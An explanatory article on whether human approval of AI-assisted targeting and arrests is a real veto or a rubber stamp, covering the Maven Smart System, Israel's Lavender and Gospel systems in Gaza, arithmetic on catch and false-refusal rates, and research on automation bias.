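# Human approval of automated force: when a veto is real and when it is a rubber stamp

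## What it means for a human to approve automated force

Human approval of automated force means that software proposes a target or a suspect and a person must consent before anyone fires a weapon or makes an arrest. Armed forces use it because software can search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals far faster than any staff, but governments still want a person to answer for the result. In the best-documented case, United States forces used a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led that campaign, wrote on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as quoted in a brief on such systems from CSET, a research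 centre at Georgetown University.

Cooper's statement settles who decides, but whether that person could in practice say no is a harder question. The approver is the person whose consent the rules require, and a nomination is the target, suspect or action that software puts forward. A rubber stamp is an approver who passes almost every nomination regardless of its merits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the phrase in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for someone who launches an attack based solely on a system's output, without weighing the other information reasonably available.

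### From sensor to strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a truck that may carry a missile launcher. Maven takes in the image along with many other feeds. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision software labels the truck and puts a yellow box around it on the user's screen. At this stage, the nomination is a guess about what the object is. In the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which refined the system over years of exercises, the whole staff receives the detection at once. An artillery intelligence officer and the imagery analysts then vet it against a list of high-priority targets, as *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes. This is the first point at which a human can stop the process. The analyst may see that the suspected launcher is a water tanker, or that the truck matches nothing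 on the list.

More people are involved between the analyst and the explosion, at least when staff plan a strike in advance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the sequence. Intelligence staff keep a database of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches each target with a munition, and a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for the units that will fly. The lawyer advises, and the weaponeer can report that no available munition suits the target, but the commander can refuse the strike outright. A pilot or gun crew can still hold fire, though they usually have an order and a location rather than the evidence for the strike.

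Maven puts much of this path on one screen. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or guns by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack without changing programs. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers wasted time, but each also gave someone a chance to look again. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the most efficient American targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions evenly, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

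CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. Defense One disagrees, citing the strike on a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab as evidence that the software now moves targets along faster than people can validate them. CSIS's figures cover speed, staff and targets. The public record of Maven does not include the number of bad target nominations that reviewers stopped, which would be needed to support a claim about rigour.

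An arrest can follow much the same steps, carried out by different people. Software flags a face, a name or a phone, and a detective or analyst looks at the match. A supervisor or judge may have to sign before officers go to make the arrest. Armed forces are exploring similar tools for deciding whom to detain, and the ICRC warns that authorities who step back from direct contact with detainees lose insights they need for sound decisions. An arresting officer meets the suspect and can notice that he is twenty years older than the person being sought, a chance that a missile crew seldom gets.

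### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military technology describe the human's role in terms of a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without anyone supervising the individual attack. If an operator doesn't respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming, an in-the-loop system holds fire, while an on-the-loop system shoots.

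The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person. A weapon designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement is called "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. According to *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a United Nations expert group has since agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons that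 largely matches the American one.

The same machine can have a human on the loop or in the loop. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene in a mission the drone could complete alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which puts the human in the loop. That veto depends on company design choices and operating procedure, and a change of procedure could remove it.

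Decision-support systems such as Maven gather data and make recommendations, but leave the formal decision to a person. Autonomous weapons are different, and older than the current debate. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars in the early 1990s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) suggests that people may be less prone to offload their judgement onto autonomous weapons. That is plausible, since nobody has to judge each target. Rubber-stamping is mainly a problem of decision support, where a person still has to approve the decision. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the United States has no rule requiring a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often cite one.

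### Why refusal matters politically

Rulers have seldom been able to use force by themselves. They needed soldiers to shoot, police to arrest and clerks to compile the lists, and any of these people could refuse, stall or do the job badly. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *On Violence* that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture depends on secret police and informers, and that only robot soldiers could end that dependence (the passage is reprinted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. The parliament also voted down the president's martial-law decree within hours, so it is hard to tell how much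 the commanders' refusals contributed.

An approval requirement is meant to preserve some of this dependence after software has taken over most of the labour. How much it preserves depends partly on how many people are still involved. If one person in a hundred would balk at a given order, a staff of 2,000 contains about twenty such people, while a group of 20 will usually contain none. Most of the 2,000 never held a formal veto, but they knew what was happening and could stall. When software takes over their work, their combined political influence passes to a few approvers, whom a government can choose carefully.

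The consent of soldiers and police was never a dependable check, since they have carried out many atrocities on orders. An officer who can stall an unlawful order can also stall a lawful one from an elected government. Forethought concedes that safeguards may slow the adoption of AI, and that a democracy has to survive its foreign rivals before it can protect anything. Developers could also build the refusal of unlawful orders into the software. Anthropic tells its Claude models in a published constitution to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts. A model might refuse where a frightened lieutenant would give way, but its refusal would depend on whoever trains it, and a government could buy or build a different model.

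### Catching a mistake and refusing a wrong

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computerised warning of an American missile launch, correctly judged it false, and did not alert his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, treats him as the figure people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. Petrov caught a factual error by the machine. The South Korean commanders faced a different problem, because the parliament building had been correctly identified and the order itself was wrong.

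Error-catching means rejecting a nomination because the system's output or data is factually wrong. Principled refusal means rejecting it because the act is unlawful or wrong even if the facts are right. Some cases mix the two. A commander who declines to bomb a real fighter in a crowded building may doubt the software's estimate of how many civilians are inside, or may accept the estimate and find the number too high. The distinction matters for policy because better software reduces the need for error-catching but does not prevent wrongful orders. A government could use even a perfectly accurate system to identify critics for arrest.

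Most experiments measure only whether people catch errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a typical one, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet identified a target in a hypothetical scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The design measures automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. The cadets did better than a demographically similar sample of 702 members of the public in nine countries. This is useful evidence about judgement under advice, but the task was to identify the target correctly, so any mistake was factual. Cadets did not have to decide whether to spare a correctly identified target, and no superior was waiting for their approval. The survey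 took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points for it.

### Measuring the strength of a veto

Two numbers describe how well an approver refuses. The catch rate, h, is the share of nominations that should be refused which the approver does refuse. The false refusal rate, f, is the share of sound nominations which the approver refuses. Let e be the machine's error rate, the share of its nominations that are wrong. Of all nominations, a fraction e(1 − h) are wrong and get through, and a fraction (1 − e)(1 − f) are sound and get through. The share of approved nominations that are wrong is therefore

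e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

If a machine makes 1,000 nominations with an error rate of 10%, 100 are wrong and 900 are sound. Keating cites 10% as the upper figure for the error rate of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza.

| Approver | h | f | Refused | Wrong approvals | Sound approvals | Share of approvals wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
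| Refuses at random | 30% | 30% | 300 | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| Refuses selectively | 50% | 5% | 95 | 50 | 855 | about 5.5% |
| Distrusts the machine when it is right | 20% | 40% | 380 | 80 | 540 | about 12.9% |

The random refuser turns down nearly a third of all strikes, yet one approved strike in ten is still wrong. The number of wrong strikes falls from 100 to 70 only because there are fewer strikes of every kind, and a commander could get the same result by switching the system off for part of the day. The selective approver refuses less than a third as often and nearly halves the share of approved strikes that are wrong. So the approval rate alone does not show whether an approver is taking care or rubber-stamping. The gap between h and f matters instead, because the share of wrong approvals drops below the machine's own error rate only when h is larger than f.

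To bring wrong approvals down to 1% with f at 5%, this approver would have to catch about 91% of the errors. A second reviewer helps if the two judge independently. With h at 50% and f at 5% for each, about 3% of the approvals that pass both reviews would be wrong. If both look at the same screen and trust the same outdated database, the second will tend to miss what the first missed, and the figure stays near 5.5% however many people sign.

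The formula also covers principled refusal if e counts every nomination that should be refused, for any reason. But when a whole campaign is unlawful, e is 100%, and every nomination the approver lets through is wrong, whatever the value of h. Only the number of refusals matters in that case, and a catch rate from an experiment on mistaken identity does not predict that number.

### Information, time and protection

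Three conditions decide whether an approver can combine a high h with a low f. The first is information. An approver who sees only the machine's conclusion cannot tell sound nominations from unsound ones, so any refusals will fall on both alike, as in the random case. The ICRC therefore recommends that developers let users challenge a system's output and show them how current the underlying data are. The second is time, because approvers cannot use evidence they have no time to read. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that Cooper has praised AI tools for cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, but a person may have spent some of those hours checking.

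Protection concerns what happens to the approver after saying no. An approver with all the evidence and enough time may still approve a nomination they know to be wrong if refusing would mean a ruined career or a court martial. The danger is often modest when the approver is catching an error, since commanders also have reasons to want mistakes found. It is greater when the approver refuses on principle, because that implies the commander is doing wrong.

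## How long approvers have: the Gaza target lists

The best-known figure for how long an approver spends on a target is 20 seconds. It comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call six months into Israel's war in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham how the army had used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said, and later reporting supports parts of both accounts.

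### From a score to a strike

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known operatives, so people who resembled them scored highly. The commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a pseudonymous book, in which traits such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months raised a person's score. Officers chose a cut-off, and anyone above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior operatives.

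About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use. From that point, Abraham's sources said, nobody had to look at the raw intelligence behind a name. For suspected junior militants, an officer had to check only that the target was male. The army assumed that the armed groups had no female members, so a woman on the list was probably an error.

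The 20 seconds refers to this check. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent that long on each name, did dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Even 90 such checks would take only half an hour, so B. doesn't seem to have been rushing at this step. The check was short because he had so little to check, and spending ten more minutes deciding whether a voice was male would have caught no more mistakes. B. said most of Lavender's errors came from phones that a militant had handed to a son, a brother or some other man, and a check for women misses all of those.

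Checking that the target is male can stop a wrong nomination only if the person is a woman. If one in ten of the people wrongly nominated were women, the check would reduce an error rate of 10% among nominations to about 9% among approvals.

After an officer approved a name, other software linked the person to a family home. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them went home. Officers then chose a bomb and compared the number of civilians likely to die with the number the army allowed. Two of Abraham's sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. Sometimes the man was not in the house when the bomb hit it, because nobody had checked again in real time.

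Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings as targets, including the homes of suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, quotes the former army chief Aviv Kochavi as saying that staff once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. A former intelligence officer told the magazine that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

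The two systems were connected, according to *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. Estimates from various programs fed into Gospel, which analysts could query. An analyst vetted Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer placed those that passed in the "target bank", the army's store of targets ready to strike.

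### The dispute over the 20 seconds

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the officers' account in a statement to the Guardian. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it weighs the expected civilian harm for each one. It also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with the accounts of three people who told Dwoskin that Lavender scored people on their likelihood of being a militant. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described ranking people this way.

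The IDF's claim about independent examination is harder to judge, because a directive records only what analysts are supposed to do. The statement gives no review times, and the IDF had still not disclosed any two months later, when Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, surveyed the debate in the Lieber Institute's *Israel-Hamas 2024 Symposium* (2024).

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and his colleague Gal Dahan offer a more specific defence. They say the quick check comes at a very early stage, before an intelligence officer's suggestion goes to a "target room", where lawyers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine it and sometimes reject it. Mimran and Dahan still call the report alarming if accurate, and they concede that nominating targets fast with little time for review may not meet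 the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

B. described a different order of events. He said that once he had confirmed a target was a man, bombing the target was permitted, subject to a check on civilian harm. On his account, the quick look was the last time anyone asked whether the man was a militant, while Mimran and Dahan place it near the start of the process. Both accounts could be right if they describe different targets or different weeks.

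Dwoskin's reporting, based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, supports parts of each version. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Even the shortest time is nine times B.'s figure. But she also reports that the army, which had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, cut this to one at the outset of the war. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration, and at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. This supports Abraham on the male-only check, although the two reporters' anonymous sources may overlap. The Guardian's story adds less, because +972 had shared its accounts with that newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

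Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, think the report of seconds-long decisions was probably wrong. In a footnote that cites only Dwoskin's investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted, meaning Israel's rules of engagement. The range of three minutes to five hours is evidence against 20 seconds as a typical vetting time, but it doesn't refute B., since the same investigation also reports the male-only check. The two explanations are also compatible, since Abraham's sources said the army dropped individual checks because it had accepted a 10% error rate.

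Some second-hand evidence supports the idea that commanders worked with accepted confidence levels. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer with Israeli military contacts says that 80% was generally enough to confirm a strike. He says the figure might be 95% for a low-value target and as low as 60% for a high-value one. If such a score is an accurate probability, a strike approved at 60% has a two-in-five chance of being aimed at the wrong person, unless a reviewer adds information the software lacked.

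In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) tries to reconcile the accounts. He suggests that the IDF describes how it designed the tools, while the officers describe how a shocked and angry army used them. As support, he cites the air force's announcement of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, too few for diligent review.

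His numbers leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is little time to review a strike on a house full of people but 50 times as long as B.'s check. Another army count, of 2,687 targets in the first five days, would allow 27 minutes. These strikes came before the army approved Lavender's lists for general use, so they are weak evidence of how quickly anyone reviewed those names. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied to Elliott that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that legal review of every file is often impossible in a large war. He also recalled that his own reviews had averted civilian deaths several times.

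The officers Abraham interviewed knew their own instructions and habits, but they could not know the average across the army. Several described the male-only check, but only B. gave the 20-second figure. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests only on testimony. He explains in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his sources are whistleblowers and others see nothing wrong with what they did. B. seems closer to the second group. He told Abraham that the statistical method had "proven itself", and that he trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. So he had little reason to make his own checks sound more careless than they were.

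The IDF could settle much of this by opening its systems to outsiders. Without that access, nobody can fully test the claims, as the London defence think tank RUSI points out in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. The public does not know how review times varied across the 37,000 names, how many names reviewers rejected, or how many of the people bombed were on the list by mistake.

### The hours a careful review would take

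At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five ordinary working weeks. At 30 minutes each, the same list would take 18,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work. The table also shows how many people it would take to finish the list in two weeks if each worked 12 hours a day without a day off. The rows for three minutes and five hours use the range Dwoskin reports.

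| Time per name | Person-hours for 37,000 names | People needed to finish in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 110 |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | about 1,100 |

The target centre had about 300 soldiers. If they had worked only on Lavender's names for two weeks, they would have had about 82 minutes for each. But they also had buildings to vet, and the list kept changing. Not all of them could have judged an intercepted call in Arabic, especially after Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists before the war. Still, even 100 people could have given each name 27 minutes, so a shortage of staff is not enough to explain a 20-second check. One intelligence officer gave Abraham a simpler explanation, that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time but verifying a junior militant was not.

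Approvers have less time for each target when many arrive at once. A single approver facing 1,000 targets in a day, roughly the pace at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, would have 86 seconds for each, without sleeping. Spending half an hour on each target would require 21 approvers on duty around the clock. A rule that only requires a human to approve each strike permits either arrangement.

### Who sets the pace

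The average review time follows from three numbers:

time per target = (approvers on duty × hours available) / targets to review

Commanders have a lot of control over all three. Before the war, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign off on it, according to Guardian interviews quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Demand for targets rose sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The IDF said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In earlier Gaza wars, intelligence sources told +972 Magazine, the air force had run out of worthwhile targets at 100 to 200 a day.

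According to Abraham's and +972's sources, staff in the army's targeting division believed that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. B. said commanders shouted at his team to bring more targets. On days when the team ran short, it lowered Lavender's cut-off, which added police officers and civil defence workers to the list. Another officer said he once put about 1,200 new targets into the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped.

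Lowering the cut-off also makes the list less accurate, since the software rated the added names less likely to be militants than those already on it. Suppose 10% of the names on a list of 20,000 are wrong, and a lower cut-off adds 10,000 names, of which 40% are wrong. The list's error rate doubles to 20%, and the same reviewers have a third less time for each name. The 90% accuracy the army found in its sample applied only to the cut-off in use at the time. It also depended on what counted as being in Hamas. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified Hamas members.

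A long target list should make it easier for approvers to reject names. One officer told Abraham that when a strike fell through, staff moved straight on to the next target, because another 36,000 were waiting. Rejecting a doubtful name would have set the campaign back very little, so the army could have accepted wrongly rejecting many valid targets. A quota discourages rejection, because each rejected name still counts as lost output for the team that rejected it.

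More time would have made little difference to officers who objected on principle. An officer who thought that killing one junior militant did not justify killing 15 civilians disagreed with the policy, and could see that in seconds. B. said the army at one point cut the limit from 15 civilians to five, which made it hard to bomb a man whose whole family was at home. It later raised the limit again.

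### What time pressure does to judgement

People adapt to a deadline by changing how they decide. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked people to choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which figures they looked at. With only 15 seconds for a choice, people read faster and skipped much of the information. They also tended to compare the gambles one feature at a time rather than evaluate each gamble as a whole. A hurried approver has the same reasons to skip most of a file, although approving an air strike is very different from choosing a gamble.

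How much this reduces accuracy depends on the task. A standard model in psychology treats judgement as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. In its simplest form, the ability to tell sound cases from unsound ones grows with the square root of the time spent. Psychologists measure that ability with d′, the gap between the average evidence for each kind of case, divided by the random spread in the evidence. If an approver with half an hour has a d′ of 2, they could catch 64% of wrong nominations while refusing only 5% of sound ones. Twenty seconds is one ninetieth of that time, so d′ falls by a factor of about 9.5, to 0.21. If the approver still refuses 5% of sound nominations, they catch only about 8% of wrong ones, barely more than the 5% they would catch by refusing at random.

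These numbers are only an illustration. In practice, approvers don't learn at a steady rate, because one photograph can settle a case in five seconds and an hour with a useless file settles nothing. The model also leaves out a social effect. According to the Lieber Institute's survey, Mimran has said that commanders under pressure are more likely to accept an AI recommendation.

A quick check can still be useful. In computer simulations, Payne and his colleagues found that some simple rules beat a thorough method that ran out of time. But the rule has to catch the likely mistakes, and the male-only check was poorly suited to that. If B. was right that most errors came from phones that had passed to someone else, an officer would have done better to check whether the man using the phone was the man on the list, though that would probably have taken more than 20 seconds.

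### When a short final look is enough

Defenders of fast approval can fairly argue that, when the target bank operated as it did before the war, the final approver didn't need to repeat everyone else's work. Dwoskin's sources said that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. If a tunnel entrance had passed these checks, a final approver could reasonably spend a minute confirming that nothing had changed. Elliott adds that even a previously approved target needs a fresh estimate of civilian harm.

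The reply is much weaker for the junior militants on Lavender's list, because the army had also cut the earlier stages. One of Dwoskin's sources thought halving the intelligence work after a Lavender nomination was acceptable in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work".

Earlier work can also go out of date, or be worse than it looks. A soldier told Dwoskin about a program his unit used to estimate civilian casualties for a planned bombing of about 50 buildings. It compared the number of phones connecting to a nearby cell tower with the number of people estimated to live in the district. If it put a building's occupancy at 25% or less, it showed a green light, and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed anyone whose phone was off and children who had no phone. A commander with a minute to decide would see the green light but would have no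 quick way to tell how weak the estimate was.

An approver who decides quickly therefore needs a file that shows what earlier reviewers checked and when. According to Dwoskin, reports to senior Israeli commanders often did not even show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source.

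## Why reviewers agree with the machine

An approver with plenty of time can still pass a bad nomination, because people tend to check less once a machine has given them an answer. Psychologists began studying this tendency, called automation bias, in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. They divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of omission, the machine gives no alert, so the person does nothing about a problem they could have seen. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice even though better evidence is available.

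A target approver can make either error. Suppose the software normally marks hospitals near a target, but one hospital is missing from its map. An approver who relies on the marks and never looks at the photograph makes an error of omission. If the software labels a bakery as a weapons store and the approver consents despite a photograph of people queueing for bread, the approver makes an error of commission.

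### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and they had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a waypoint. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

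The flights contained 100 events, and the aid gave no prompt for six of them. Students with the aid missed 41% of those six events, while students without it missed 3%. On another six occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 65% of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

This amounts to a catch rate of about 35%. The students responded correctly to 83 of the 88 events for which the aid gave the right instruction, so their false refusal rate was at most about 6%. They were poor at catching errors, but better than a rubber stamp. The aid raised the average score across all 100 events from about 84 to 89. That total makes the aid look like a success, and for most purposes it was. The students did worse with the aid than without it only when it failed, which is when a human check matters.

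Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

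Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots explaining their decisions tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared. If people who approve targets do the same, their sincere statements that they checked the other evidence are weak proof that they did.

### Why people check less

One proposed cause is that people turn their attention to other things when a machine watches the gauges, and a busy approver has many other things to do, but the evidence that workload drives the errors is mixed. Skitka's students followed the moving target no better with the aid, so any attention it freed did not improve their flying. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. People made errors of both kinds, but harder tasks and interruptions did not increase them. Giving an approver a quiet room and fewer files may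 therefore help less than expected.

Reviewers also agree with the machine because it has been accurate before and they have learned to trust it. Kahn and colleagues report that a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for armed forces, because improving the software can weaken the human check on it.

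An experiment with radiologists shows how quickly people can learn this trust. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82% to 46%.

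People may also check less because they feel that the machine shares the responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, and Skitka's team suspected that they treat a computer as another group member. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. That doesn't prove the feeling caused the errors, because students who had relied on the aid may have described it that way afterwards.

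Skitka's team then compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the second person made no significant difference. On average, the crews missed 31% of the unprompted events and followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, but officers who co-sign target files usually have other work too.

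Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their decisions did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling all this "over-reliance", because the same error can have several causes and a remedy for one may not affect the others. An approver who never opens the photograph needs a different remedy from one who studies it but sees a weapons store because of the label.

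### When mistakes are rare

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear, which is called the prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners. For an approver, the rare target is a wrong nomination among many sound ones.

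The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) say in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that studies consistently find this higher threshold for reporting a target. People's ability to tell targets from other objects, measured by d′, changes much less.

Some of this shift is reasonable. Let e again be the machine's error rate, and let k be how many times worse it is to approve a wrong nomination than to refuse a sound one. An approver who wants to do the least harm should refuse only when

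P(evidence if wrong) / P(evidence if sound) > (1 − e) / (e × k)

If one nomination in ten is wrong, and approving a wrong nomination is as bad as vetoing a sound one, a veto is justified only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to come from a wrong nomination as from a sound one. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the evidence must be more than 99 times as likely. The table shows the effect on an approver with a d′ of 2.

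| Share of nominations wrong | k | Ratio needed to refuse | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |

The approver is equally perceptive and diligent in every row, yet the catch rate falls from 46% to 10% when the machine's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. Wrong approvals still fall, from about 54 to nine per 1,000 nominations, but almost entirely because the machine makes fewer errors. In the last row, the approver restores most of the catch rate by treating a wrongful strike as ten times worse than a missed target. The approver would then reject about 16 sound nominations in every 1,000, which a commander under pressure to produce targets may not accept.

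People also get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of images contained a target and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An approver whose mind has wandered isn't weighing the evidence against any threshold.

The effect may be weaker in war than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which it appeared only when participants received feedback on their accuracy, apparently because they learned from it how rare the targets were. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks did the opposite and began to count borderline cases as targets. People who approve air strikes seldom get prompt feedback, so they may not learn from experience that errors are rare. But their commanders can create the same expectation by telling them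 the software is 99% accurate.

### Aircraft and simulated drone strikes

Most of this research comes from medicine and aviation, but a few experiments use military tasks. The largest, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

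People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Giving military approvers only a short introduction to AI could therefore make them more deferential. However, switching is not always a mistake. Participants had correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want advice.

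Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets the same task and drew their comparison group from this earlier sample. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and members of the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

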